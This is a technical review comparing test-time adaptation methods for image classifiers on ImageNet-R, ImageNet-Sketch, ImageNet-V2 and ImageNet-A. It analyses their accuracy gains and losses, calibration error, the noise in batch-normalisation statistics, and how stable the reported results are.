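The value of $\beta$ hardly matters on Gaussian noise, but on ImageNet-R a value of 0.1 takes the model 11.7 points below its unadapted accuracy. Niu and colleagues attribute this drop to a bias in the objective when $\beta$ is small, which makes the search reward prompts that overshoot on the current batch to make up for errors in older ones. Tuning $\beta$ on Gaussian noise would not have revealed the problem. From 0.3 upwards, ImageNet-R accuracy varies between 62.6% and 64.2% with no trend. That 1.6-point range is more than twice the 0.6-point gap between the best and worst of Tent, SAR, CoTTA and FOA in the same paper, so the paper gives no grounds for ranking those four on ImageNet-R.

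### ImageNet-Sketch

Niu and colleagues tested ImageNet-Sketch, but Schneider and colleagues and *Tempora* did not. They used the same transformer, batches of 64 and one pass over the dataset, which they count as 50,899 images. Their comparison does not include EATA. They used the same methods on ImageNet-R, so the results on the two datasets can be compared.

| Method | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Share of error removed (%) | Gain on ImageNet-R (points) | Share of error removed on ImageNet-R (%) |
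| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 44.9 | – | – | – | – |
| LAME | 44.4 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| T3A | 48.5 | 3.6 | 7 | −1.5 | −4 |
| SAR | 48.7 | 3.8 | 7 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Tent | 49.1 | 4.2 | 8 | 4.4 | 11 |
| FOA | 49.9 | 5.0 | 9 | 4.3 | 11 |
| CoTTA | 50.0 | 5.1 | 9 | 4.0 | 10 |

LAME slightly lowers accuracy on both datasets. It adjusts the output probabilities so that images with similar features get similar predictions, which helps mainly when a stream contains long runs of the same class, and these streams don't.

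The four methods that help on both datasets gain between 3.8 and 5.1 points on sketches. With this many images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.22 points, and the error of a paired difference is usually smaller. CoTTA's 1.3-point lead over SAR is probably real for these runs, while its 0.1-point lead over FOA amounts to about 50 images. Different settings could change the order, as they do on ImageNet-R. The learning rates were fixed in advance (0.001 for Tent and SAR, 0.05 for CoTTA) and not tuned on sketches.

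Later methods score higher on ImageNet-Sketch. DOME, from a 2026 paper, reaches 53.9%, against 50.3% for DeYO in the same comparison. If the source model is the usual ViT-B/16 with 44.9% accuracy, DOME gains 9.0 points, removing 16% of the error, and DeYO gains 5.4 points, removing 10%. DeYO's figure would then be just above CoTTA's and FOA's, about as expected from ImageNet-R. DOME's gain would be comparable to CMF's on ImageNet-R. DOME's result is worth checking with the same source weights before anyone builds on it.

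Accuracy hides a cost that is larger on sketches than on renditions. Niu and colleagues also report the expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. The calculation sorts the predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

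| Method | Calibration error on ImageNet-R (%) | Calibration error on ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| FOA | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| SAR | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| CoTTA | 2.8 | 17.9 |
| Tent | 7.2 | 22.8 |
| T3A | 25.9 | 37.4 |

If Tent's calibration error on sketches is all overconfidence, the adapted model is on average about 72% confident in its answers and right 49% of the time. Entropy minimisation has this effect by design, since it raises confidence in wrong predictions along with right ones, and more than half of the source model's predictions on ImageNet-Sketch are wrong. FOA avoids it because its objective also ties the features to the statistics of clean images. Overconfidence matters little to somebody who only needs the top prediction, but it is a problem when uncertain images are sent to a person for review, because far fewer of the wrong answers will look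 uncertain after Tent. For that use, FOA's extra computing time gives better calibration on ImageNet-Sketch, which the accuracy column doesn't show.

### Whether sketches follow renditions

ImageNet-R is a decent guide to whether a method will help on ImageNet-Sketch, since five of the six methods change accuracy in the same direction on both. The exception is T3A, which loses 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and gains 3.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, for no reason evident from its design. The ranking of the methods carries over poorly, with Tent first on ImageNet-R and third on ImageNet-Sketch, and CoTTA the reverse. But the methods are so close together on ImageNet-R that their order there could be chance.

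Part of the agreement also comes from line drawings that appear in both datasets. ImageNet-R file names include the type of rendition, so the sketches can easily be scored separately from the paintings, toys and tattoos. If the gain on the rest of ImageNet-R is as large as on its sketches, the two datasets provide separate evidence. Otherwise, a good part of the ImageNet-R gain repeats the ImageNet-Sketch gain.

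The shares are also hard to compare directly because ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000. Errors on ImageNet-Sketch are often confusions between similar dog breeds, which feature correction cannot resolve. Restricting ImageNet-Sketch to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, with the same mask, would leave about 10,000 images and remove the difference in classes.

Whether the gains are modest depends on the method and the measure. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, BN adaptation and Tent remove 5% and 9% of the error, which is modest. CMF removes 15%, which is harder to call modest, though it is less than half of the 38% it removes on ImageNet-C. The contrast with ImageNet-C is weaker on the transformer, where CMF gains 6.7 points on ImageNet-R and 13.5 on ImageNet-C. Its gain in points on ImageNet-R is thus half its gain on ImageNet-C, compared with one third for the ResNet-50.

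In the averages of Niu and colleagues, Tent on the transformer gains about as much on ImageNet-R (4.4 points) and ImageNet-Sketch (4.2) as on ImageNet-C (4.1). The ImageNet-C average includes the collapse on fog, and over the other 14 corruptions Tent gains 8.9 points. Its gains on renditions and sketches are therefore about half its gain on the corruptions where it works, and it did not collapse on either dataset.

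## Results on ImageNet-V2

Adaptation recovers almost none of the accuracy that ImageNet classifiers lose on ImageNet-V2, and several methods lower accuracy slightly further. An unadapted ResNet-50 drops 12.9 points, from 76.1% on the ImageNet validation set to 63.2% on ImageNet-V2.

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) tested BN adaptation that normalises each batch with its own statistics instead of the stored ones ($N=0$). The table lists their ResNet-50 result with those from *Tempora*.

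| Experiment | Method | Source model (%) | Adapted (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nado and colleagues | BN adaptation | 62.0 | 58.3 | −3.7 |
| *Tempora* | BN adaptation | 63.2 | 62.6 | −0.6 |
| *Tempora* | Tent | 63.2 | 62.9 | −0.3 |
| *Tempora* | SAR | 63.2 | 62.9 | −0.3 |
| *Tempora* | ETA | 63.2 | 63.1 | −0.1 |

Schneider and colleagues also found no gain. They plotted a ResNet-50's error against the number of test images used to compute the statistics, on both ImageNet-V2 and the ordinary validation images. On both, the adapted model's error approaches the source model's as the batch grows but doesn't fall below it.

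### Noise in the batch statistics

On ImageNet-R, adaptation helped once the batch was larger than a break-even size $n^*$, which depended on how far the channel statistics had shifted from their training values. If they haven't shifted at all, $n^*$ is infinite, because the stored averages come from over a million training photographs and a small batch can only give a noisier estimate of the same statistics.

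The size of this noise is easy to estimate in the simplified model of a channel as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of $n$ images misses the true mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Blending in $N$ pseudo-images' worth of stored statistics reduces the typical miss to $\sigma\sqrt{n}/(N+n)$. A running average that gives each new batch a weight $m$ settles at

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{m}{(2-m)\,n}}$$

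| Statistics the layer uses | Typical error of the mean, in units of $\sigma$ |
| --- | --- |
| One batch of 8 | 0.35 |
| One batch of 64 | 0.125 |
| One batch of 100 | 0.10 |
| One batch of 2,048 | 0.02 |
| Batch of 64 blended with $N=16$ | 0.10 |
| Batch of 64 blended with $N=128$ | 0.04 |
| Running average over batches of 64, $m=0.1$ | 0.03 |
| Stored training statistics, no shift | about 0 |

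With $m=0.1$, the default in PyTorch, the running average is as precise as a single batch of about 1,200 images. The errors in a real network are probably smaller than those in the table, because a channel's mean also averages over the positions in each image. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, though, so they add much less information than extra images would.

The noise matters because it depends on which classes are in the batch. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a random batch of 64 contains 7.7 dogs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Re-centring a batch with 11 dogs removes some of the evidence that an image shows a dog, though the effect is weaker than in a batch of only strawberries. The next batch may have the opposite bias. In a ResNet-50, this happens at each of the 53 normalisation layers.

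The noise explains why BN adaptation loses accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but it doesn't fully explain why one experiment lost 3.7 points and the other 0.6. BN adaptation in *Tempora* keeps a running average across batches, which would fit the smaller loss. However, Tent, as designed, normalises each batch of 64 with that batch's own statistics, and it lost only 0.3 points. Tent's learning may recover most of the accuracy lost to noisy statistics. Alternatively, the noise in batches of 64 may lower accuracy by well under a point, in which case the 3.7-point loss needs another explanation.

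Batch size is not an obvious cause. Nado and colleagues used batches of 100 on ImageNet-C, and if they did the same on ImageNet-V2, their statistics were less noisy than Tent's. Their network also had different weights, and any grouping of similar classes in the stream would have increased the loss. Separating these causes would require running one set of weights on one shuffled stream, with and without the running average, at several batch sizes.

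The statistics don't have to come from the batch being classified. On ImageNet-C, Nado and colleagues computed them on the first batch of 500 images and reused them for the rest of the test set, which did only marginally worse than computing fresh statistics for every batch. On unshifted photographs, the error of the mean at 500 images would be about 0.045$\sigma$, roughly a third of the error at 64. A user who can't rule out an unshifted stream could therefore estimate the statistics once on a large sample and reuse them.

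### Why accuracy drops when the statistics match

Schneider and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic shift between ImageNet's training photographs and ImageNet-V2, and they take their result as further evidence that the two are samples from the same distribution. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far, since the same network still makes about 13 more mistakes per 100 images on ImageNet-V2. Means and variances are averages over many images, so they can match even when the individual images are harder. A photograph of a lynx half hidden behind a tree has much the same colours and textures as one of a lynx in full view.

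Recht and colleagues attribute the accuracy drop to the new images being slightly harder, as measured by selection frequency. Averaged over the models they tested, accuracy was about 12 points lower on Matched Frequency than on the original validation set, about 3 points lower on Threshold0.7, and about 2 points higher on Top Images. Changing the selection rule thus moved accuracy by about 14 points, with no change of medium or style.

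This doesn't explain the drop on Matched Frequency, which was supposed to have the same selection frequencies as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the true frequencies differ. Only a limited number of workers judged each image, so the measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, and matching on it favours the pool with more bad images.

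For example, suppose workers select a clear image 80% of the time and an ambiguous one 50% of the time. Suppose also that 20% of the old validation images are ambiguous, compared with 70% of the new pool, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered the old images. If we keep only the images that exactly 7 out of 10 workers selected, a clear image is kept with probability 0.201 and an ambiguous one with probability 0.117.

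| | Ambiguous before matching (%) | Ambiguous among images with 7 of 10 selections (%) | Their average true selection frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old validation set | 20 | 13 | 0.76 |
| New pool | 70 | 58 | 0.63 |

The two groups have identical measured frequencies, but the new images are harder because more of them reached 7 by luck. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that correcting for this bias leaves only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

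Under either account, adaptation can correct little. If an image is hard because the object is small, hidden or similar to another class, the next image in the batch is hard for a different reason, and no single correction helps both. Even if all of the unexplained remainder came from a shared change, such as newer cameras, a perfect adaptation method could recover only 3 or 4 points, compared with a gain of almost 10 points for the best ResNet-50 result on ImageNet-R.

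### Vision transformers

Adaptation can harm a transformer such as ViT-B/16 only through what it learns or how it changes the features and outputs. The table has results from three papers with nearly identical source accuracy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, introduce CAZO, which trains a small added module (an adapter) without computing gradients by backpropagation. For each batch, it does the following:

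1. Draw 20 random directions in which to nudge the adapter's parameters.
2. Run the batch through the network twice per direction, with the nudge added and then subtracted, and compare the two losses. The loss combines entropy with a penalty for features that differ from those of clean images, much like FOA's.
3. Weight each direction by its difference in loss and average them to estimate the gradient.
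4. Update the adapter, and make later nudges smaller for parameters that have recently had large gradient estimates.

| Method | Niu and colleagues (%) | Zhang and colleagues (%) | *Tempora* (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| LAME | 75.2 | 75.3 | – |
| T3A | 75.5 | 75.6 | – |
| CoTTA | 75.4 | 75.5 | – |
| FOA | 75.4 | 75.3 | – |
| CAZO | – | 75.3 | – |
| Tent | 75.2 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
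| SAR | 75.1 | 75.1 | – |
| ETA | – | – | 74.6 |
| DeYO | – | 73.5 | 73.8 |

Every method except ETA and DeYO is within 0.3 points (about 30 images) of the source model, and these differences are too small to rank the methods. In the same paper, CAZO gains 13.5 points on ImageNet-C, 4.9 on ImageNet-R and 6.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, but loses 0.1 on ImageNet-V2.

DeYO, by contrast, loses 1.9 points in one paper and 1.7 in the other. If we treat the source and adapted scores as independent, which overstates the uncertainty, the difference has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the loss is about three standard errors in both papers. Because both papers use the same 10,000 images, their agreement is better evidence against a quirk of one codebase than against a quirk of the images.

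DeYO also has one of the largest gains on ImageNet-R, 8.5 points against 4.4 for Tent in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. In *Tempora*, ETA likewise gains more than Tent on ImageNet-R and loses more on ImageNet-V2. A likely reason is that these methods give large weights to images that the model classifies confidently. For example, a prediction of 0.95 for one class and 0.05 for another has an entropy of 0.20, so ETA multiplies its loss by $e^{2.76-0.20}$, or about 13, while Tent uses a weight of 1. DeYO adds a second term to a similar weight.

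ETA and DeYO give more weight to confident predictions, and an accurate model makes many of these on ordinary photographs. At the same learning rate, both methods therefore take much larger steps than Tent. Large steps help when the images share a shift that the network can learn to correct. On ImageNet-V2, they mostly fit the network to the last few batches, including the quarter of predictions that are wrong. A smaller learning rate would probably reduce the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but also the gain on ImageNet-R.

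On the ResNet-50, by contrast, ETA loses only 0.1 points, less than BN adaptation alone. The new batch statistics disturb the features on this network, so the learning methods have this disturbance to correct.

### Confidence and calibration

In Nado and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell but expected calibration error improved. They also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a prediction that puts all probability on the true class. Lower is better for both measures. The table includes an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten ResNet-50s trained from different random seeds. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one constant, chosen on labelled validation images, before the network turns the scores into probabilities.

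| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score (× 10⁻⁴) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, stored statistics | 62.0 | 0.085 | 5.14 |
| ResNet-50, batch statistics | 58.3 | 0.065 | 5.47 |
| With temperature scaling, stored statistics | 62.0 | 0.080 | 5.13 |
| With temperature scaling, batch statistics | 58.3 | 0.060 | 5.46 |
| Ensemble of ten, stored statistics | 65.5 | 0.020 | 4.64 |
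| Ensemble of ten, batch statistics | 62.1 | 0.026 | 5.02 |

Batch statistics improve the ordinary ResNet-50's calibration only by lowering its confidence. If all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence falls by 5.7 points, from 70.5% with stored statistics to 64.8% with batch statistics. Its accuracy falls by only 3.7 points, so the gap narrows. Its Brier score, which also penalises wrong and vague predictions, gets worse. The ensemble was already well calibrated, and batch statistics made it worse on all three measures.

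So the improvement in calibration is not a reason to use BN adaptation on unshifted images. Temperature scaling also lowers confidence, but it doesn't change accuracy, because dividing every score by the same constant leaves the top class the same. It improves calibration only slightly here because the constant was chosen on the ImageNet validation set, where the network is less overconfident. The ensemble is better calibrated and more accurate than any of the single networks, but it needs more computation.

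On the transformer, most methods improve calibration with little change in accuracy. Niu and colleagues report that the source model's calibration error on ImageNet-V2 is 5.6%, and that it falls to 5.0% with LAME, 4.5% with Tent, 3.4% with CoTTA, 3.2% with FOA and 2.7% with SAR. Tent's improvement is surprising, since it raised calibration error on ImageNet-Sketch from 7.9% to 22.8%. The simplest explanation is that this transformer is underconfident on ordinary photographs, so Tent helps there by increasing its confidence. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy would test this, since calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

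T3A has an accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet-V2, one of the highest in the table, but its calibration error is 23.4%. Its predicted probabilities have become nearly useless for deciding which predictions a person should review, and accuracy alone does not show this.

### A test for harm

Since there is little to correct, ImageNet-V2 is a poor test of how much a method can gain. It is a good test of what the method costs when a deployed classifier receives ordinary photographs, which may be most of the time. The gains and losses measured by Zhang and colleagues can be combined into a rough rule. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the streams looks like ImageNet-R and the rest like ImageNet-V2, with a reset between streams. A method that gains $g$ points on the first and loses $\ell$ on the second helps on average if

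$$f>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

DeYO gains 8.5 points on ImageNet-R and loses 1.9 on ImageNet-V2, so at least 18% of the streams have to be renditions for it to raise average accuracy. For CAZO the threshold is 2%, though its loss of 0.1 points could be chance. DeYO gains 3.6 points more than CAZO on ImageNet-R, but its average is higher only when more than a third of the streams are renditions.

The ordinary validation set could serve the same purpose, but some methods have already used its images. Niu and colleagues computed FOA's clean statistics on them, and the official EATA code computes its importance weights from the same images. Such methods could look safer on the validation set than they are. ImageNet-V2 consists of different photographs, and it is a more severe test because its higher error rate means that more wrong predictions enter the updates.

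The validation set is longer, which is an advantage because harm that builds up slowly might not show in the 157 updates that ImageNet-V2 allows with batches of 64. A careful test would use both sets and, for a method meant to run for days without a reset, a much longer stream of clean images. It should report calibration as well as accuracy and start from a source model that reproduces its published score. MEMO gained 4.5 points on ImageNet-V2 in the experiments of Cygert and colleagues, but this doesn't contradict the results above, because their unadapted ResNet-50 started that far below the usual score. Gains with CLIP, where methods average predictions over augmented views of each image, should be considered separately because the source model is different.

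## Results on ImageNet-A

A ResNet-50 starts at almost 0% on ImageNet-A because Hendrycks and colleagues removed every photograph that their ResNet-50s classified correctly. BN adaptation barely helps. Schneider and colleagues found that the error stayed above 99% at every batch size they tried. Because the dataset was filtered using ResNet-50s, Nado and colleagues tested a DenseNet-121 instead. Its accuracy rose from 1.80% to 1.87%, or about 5 more correct images out of 7,500. Rusak and colleagues applied robust pseudo-labelling to a ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

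These scores show that adaptation can't rescue a network that starts at 0% accuracy, but little else. They can't show whether adaptation does harm, because such a network has no right answers to lose. Methods that learn from their own predictions can't succeed here because every prediction they learn from is wrong, as Rusak and colleagues point out. A network that gets a third of the images right has correct predictions to learn from, and also to lose.

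Small gains from near-zero accuracy are also ambiguous. ImageNet-A consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to that network will fix a few of its errors. In the paper that introduced MEMO, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) averaged a ResNet-50's predictions over altered copies of each image, without updating the network, and accuracy rose from 0.0% to 1.6%. A ResNet-50 retrained from scratch gets 2.2%. A gain of up to about 2 points on a ResNet-50 may therefore mean only that the network differs slightly from the one used to select the images.

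Schneider and colleagues blame the network's learned features rather than its normalisation statistics. They may be right, but a ResNet-50 with near-zero accuracy is a poor test of this explanation. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks not used to filter the images also fail on them.

### Networks with something to lose

Zhang, Levine and Finn also tested networks that score well above zero. One ResNet-50 was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and another with CutMix and moment exchange (MoEx), which mix parts or features of different training images. RVT\*-small is a small vision transformer designed for robustness. Unlike ViT-B/16, it evidently contains batch-normalisation layers, since BN adaptation could be applied to it. One ResNeXt-101 was trained only on ImageNet, and the other was pre-trained on billions of Instagram images.

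The table gives gains in percentage points. "Averaging" is the method described above that makes no updates. "BN, 1 image" blends the stored statistics with those of a single test image, and "BN, 256 images" weights the stored statistics equally with those of a batch of 256. Tent used batches of 64.

| Source model | Source accuracy (%) | Averaging | BN, 1 image | MEMO | BN, 256 images | Tent, online | Tent, episodic |
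| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 3.9 | +2.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoEx + CutMix | 8.1 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +2.9 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.8 |
| RVT\*-small | 26.1 | +5.0 | −0.5 | +4.1 | −4.4 | −8.2 | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 10.0 | +6.8 | +1.2 | +5.7 | – | – | – |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 45.1 | +5.8 | −4.0 | +11.7 | – | – | – |

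Over the first four rows, Tent's small gain turns into a loss that grows with the accuracy of the source model. This is partly a floor effect, because better networks have more right answers to lose. Online Tent reduces the number of right answers by 15% on the DeepAugment + AugMix network and by 31% on each of the next two. Tent improves the same three networks by 6.3, 5.8 and 1.6 points on ImageNet-R, so it does work on them when the images share a style.

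On ImageNet-A, online Tent and episodic Tent, which resets the model after every batch, differ by at most 0.3 points, or about 20 images. On ImageNet-R, online Tent beats episodic Tent by 3 to 5 points with the same ResNet-50s. The updates accumulated over ImageNet-A evidently don't help the network, but they don't make it collapse either. Hendrycks and colleagues' cap on repeated confusions may help prevent collapse, since the wrong predictions then push the network in many directions instead of towards a few classes.

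The methods that use one image at a time do better. Zhang, Levine and Finn describe MEMO as the first adaptation method to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A, and it does so for all six networks. They say this is because a batch of ImageNet-A images has no common characteristic to correct, while MEMO adapts using a single image.

Most of MEMO's gain doesn't depend on updating the network. Simply averaging the predictions for augmented copies of an image beats MEMO on four of the six networks, including RVT\*-small. Zhang, Levine and Finn also tested that transformer with a different loss, the average entropy of the separate copies, which doesn't reward agreement between them. The gain was 4.2 points, compared with 4.1 for MEMO's own loss. The clear exception is the Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101, where MEMO gains twice as much as averaging and removes 21% of the error. Zhang, Levine and Finn suggest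 that MEMO may combine well with large-scale pretraining, but this rests on one network and should be tested on others.

### A transformer with no usable baseline, and a very large network

Deng and colleagues compare more methods on ImageNet-A, using a ViT-Base. Their own method, MGTTA, passes each gradient through a small network that retains information from earlier gradients, and updates the model with the output. The other model in the table below is Rusak and colleagues' EfficientNet-L2, which was trained with about 300 million additional images.

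| Source model | Source accuracy (%) | Method | Adapted accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Share of error removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Base | invalid | FOA | 51.5 | unknown | unknown |
| ViT-Base | invalid | SAR | 52.5 | unknown | unknown |
| ViT-Base | invalid | Tent | 52.9 | unknown | unknown |
| ViT-Base | invalid | EATA | 53.4 | unknown | unknown |
| ViT-Base | invalid | DeYO | 54.1 | unknown | unknown |
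| ViT-Base | invalid | MGTTA | 56.7 | unknown | unknown |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 83.5 | Entropy minimisation | 84.5 | +1.0 | 6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 83.5 | Robust pseudo-labelling | 85.2 | +1.7 | 10 |

The ViT-Base rows are not evidence of a gain because the printed source accuracy, 0.1%, is implausible. The error also affects the paper's averages over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, which are 34.8% for the source model and 55.3% for Tent, an apparent gain of 20.5 points. Without ImageNet-A, Tent's average gain is 4.3 points.

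The adapted scores don't show the true baseline either. FOA, SAR and Tent score within 1.4 points of each other, but this doesn't mean they had little effect, because they were just as close on ImageNet-R, where each gained about 4 points. Based on Deng and colleagues' timings, the unadapted network should classify the 7,500 images in about 8 seconds on their graphics card, so anyone with the code can measure the baseline directly.

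The ranking of the methods is still usable within limits. The standard error is about 0.6 points for an accuracy near 53% on 7,500 images, so Tent's lead over SAR (about 30 images) means little. MGTTA's lead of 2.6 points over DeYO is probably real for these runs. When Deng and colleagues removed the gradient network, MGTTA fell to 55.1%, still above DeYO, so much of its lead probably comes from its loss, which combines entropy with FOA's penalty on feature statistics.

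Rusak and colleagues report the lowest error here, 14.8%, mostly because their source model already had an error of only 16.5%. Adaptation reduced the error by 1.7 points, or about 130 images, which is almost three standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. They chose the settings on the hold-out corruptions, not on ImageNet-A. With the same network and method, adaptation reduced the error on ImageNet-R by 6.1 points, which is 26% of the source model's error there, compared with 10% on ImageNet-A. Adaptation can therefore help on ImageNet-A when most of the predictions are already right, though it helps less than on ImageNet-R.

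### How unstable the results are

"Unstable" could mean several things, and only some of them have numbers behind them.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Range on ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone (four networks) | Tent, online | −8.2 to +0.2 points |
| Backbone (six networks) | MEMO | +0.9 to +11.7 points |
| Method | RVT\*-small | −8.2 to +5.0 points |
| Method | ViT-Base | 51.5% to 56.7% accuracy |
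| Learning rate | – | apparently unmeasured |
| Seed or image order | – | apparently unmeasured |

Results depend heavily on both the backbone and the method, and the two interact. Blending in the statistics of one test image adds 1.2 points to the plain ResNeXt-101 but subtracts 4.0 from the Instagram-trained one, so whether it helps depends on the weights even when the architecture is the same. The evidence supports only this part of the instability claim.

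Learning rates probably matter too. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of vision transformers under distribution shift, sets Tent's learning rate to $5\times10^{-4}$ on ViT-S but $1\times10^{-4}$ on ViT-B. EATA's official rate is instead ten times higher on ViT-B than on ViT-S. A default rate can easily be wrong for a new backbone. But a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain all of Tent's loss on RVT\*-small, because BN adaptation, which has no learning rate, already loses 4.4 points there.

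The biggest gap in the ImageNet-A results is the lack of runs repeated with different seeds. Rusak and colleagues used three seeds for a ResNet-50, but that model fails on ImageNet-A. *NEO* (2025) reports three-seed averages for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but not for ImageNet-A, and *Tempora* tests natural shifts only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. *Later Is Better* reports that Tent, SAR and NEO give identical results across its three seeds because nothing in them is random, which implies that the images arrive in the same order every time. To measure how much results on ImageNet-A vary by chance, the seed has to change the order of the images.

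The stream is also short, at 118 batches of 64 images. An experiment on ImageNet-C by Deng and colleagues suggests how much this limits adaptation. They let each method adapt for a limited number of batches, then froze the model and classified the rest. After 100 batches, SAR had reached 1.5 of its eventual 7.2 points of gain, EATA 7.6 of 11.0 and MGTTA 15.3 of 15.8. These figures overstate what the slower methods would gain on a stream of 118 batches, where most images would be classified by a model that had barely started to adapt.

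Accuracy doesn't improve steadily during adaptation either. SAR scored 57.0% when stopped after 20 batches but 52.1% after 35, which is below the source model's 55.5%, and it later recovered. A short stream can end during such a dip, so a fair test on ImageNet-A should plot accuracy against batch number over several shuffles and compare methods only where the curves are clearly apart.

### Confident errors

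Entropy minimisation reinforces the network's existing predictions, so confident mistakes are the most harmful. It is unclear whether ImageNet-A's filter selects for them. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes the filter as deleting images that the ResNet-50 misclassified with low confidence, which would leave only confident errors. But Hendrycks and colleagues' 15% limit applies to the correct class, so the dataset could also include low-confidence errors, such as an image with 2% on the correct class and the rest spread over fifty others.

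Nado and colleagues' DenseNet-121 provides better evidence. Its calibration error on ImageNet-A is 0.407 with an accuracy of 1.8%. With so few right answers, practically all of that must be overconfidence, so the average confidence is about 42%. Suppose the network gives a wrong class 42% and spreads the other 58% evenly over 36 classes. The entropy is then

$$-0.42\ln 0.42-0.58\ln\frac{0.58}{36}\approx 2.76$$

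which is exactly the threshold that EATA and SAR use with 1,000 classes. If the remainder covers fewer classes than that, the image passes the filter and takes part in the update. An entropy filter would thus let in many typical mistakes of this network, and about 98 of every 100 predictions are mistakes.

BN adaptation lowered the DenseNet-121's confidence without raising its accuracy. Calibration error fell to 0.290, and the Brier score fell from $1.252\times10^{-3}$ to $1.148\times10^{-3}$. Nado and colleagues count this as an improvement and suggest that the stored statistics fit the filtered images badly. The scores did improve, but both Brier scores are worse than the score of about $1.0\times10^{-3}$ that a network would get by giving all 1,000 classes the same probability.

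### Small objects

The usual preprocessing shrinks an image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224 square. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested 324 views of each image, combining 36 scales with nine crop positions. Enlarging the ImageNet-A images and cropping the centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some of that gain will be the floor effect again, since the images weren't filtered using the new view, and the figure is optimistic if they chose the scale by its test accuracy. Still, it is far more than the 2 points that a freshly trained ResNet-50 gets.

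They also computed a ceiling on accuracy by counting an image as correct if at least one view gives the right answer. With 324 views and 200 classes, guessing alone could reach 100%, so ResNet-50's 66.7% on ImageNet-A is not meaningful. The ceiling for the 36 most useful views is more informative.

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard view (%) | ResNet-50, any of 36 views (%) | 36 random guesses (%) |
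| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 94.5 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2 | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 61.4 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.9 | 41.7 | 3.6 |

The ResNet-50's features are thus good enough to recognise many ImageNet-A objects when the image is suitably framed. This suggests that missing features are not the whole problem, although the upper bound assumes knowing which view to trust.

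The objects in ImageNet-A are mostly small rather than off-centre. Taesiri and colleagues computed the accuracy ceiling for each position separately, and the centre did best on every dataset, whereas off-centre objects would have favoured the outer positions. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 1 to 5 points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

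Small objects are arguably a systematic shift, since the same change of scale helps many images. But the correction belongs in the preprocessing, because scales and shifts in the normalisation layers only change how strongly a channel responds and can't enlarge an object. Methods that include cropping come closer to this correction. Taesiri and colleagues replaced MEMO's augmentations with random zoomed-in crops and report higher accuracy on several datasets. Averaging predictions over zoomed-in views helps on ImageNet-A but hurts on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so cropping isn't a safe default when the shift is unknown.

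### Misleading backgrounds

A network can also misclassify an image because it relies on the background. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* explains that the filter removes images that a network can classify using a simple spurious cue, such as a typical background. Many of the remaining images should therefore have a background that is uninformative or suggests the wrong class. When the background suggests the wrong class, entropy minimisation would reinforce the link between that background and that class. Taesiri and colleagues add that ImageNet-A has more distracting objects than ImageNet, even though Hendrycks and colleagues picked images that show one class.

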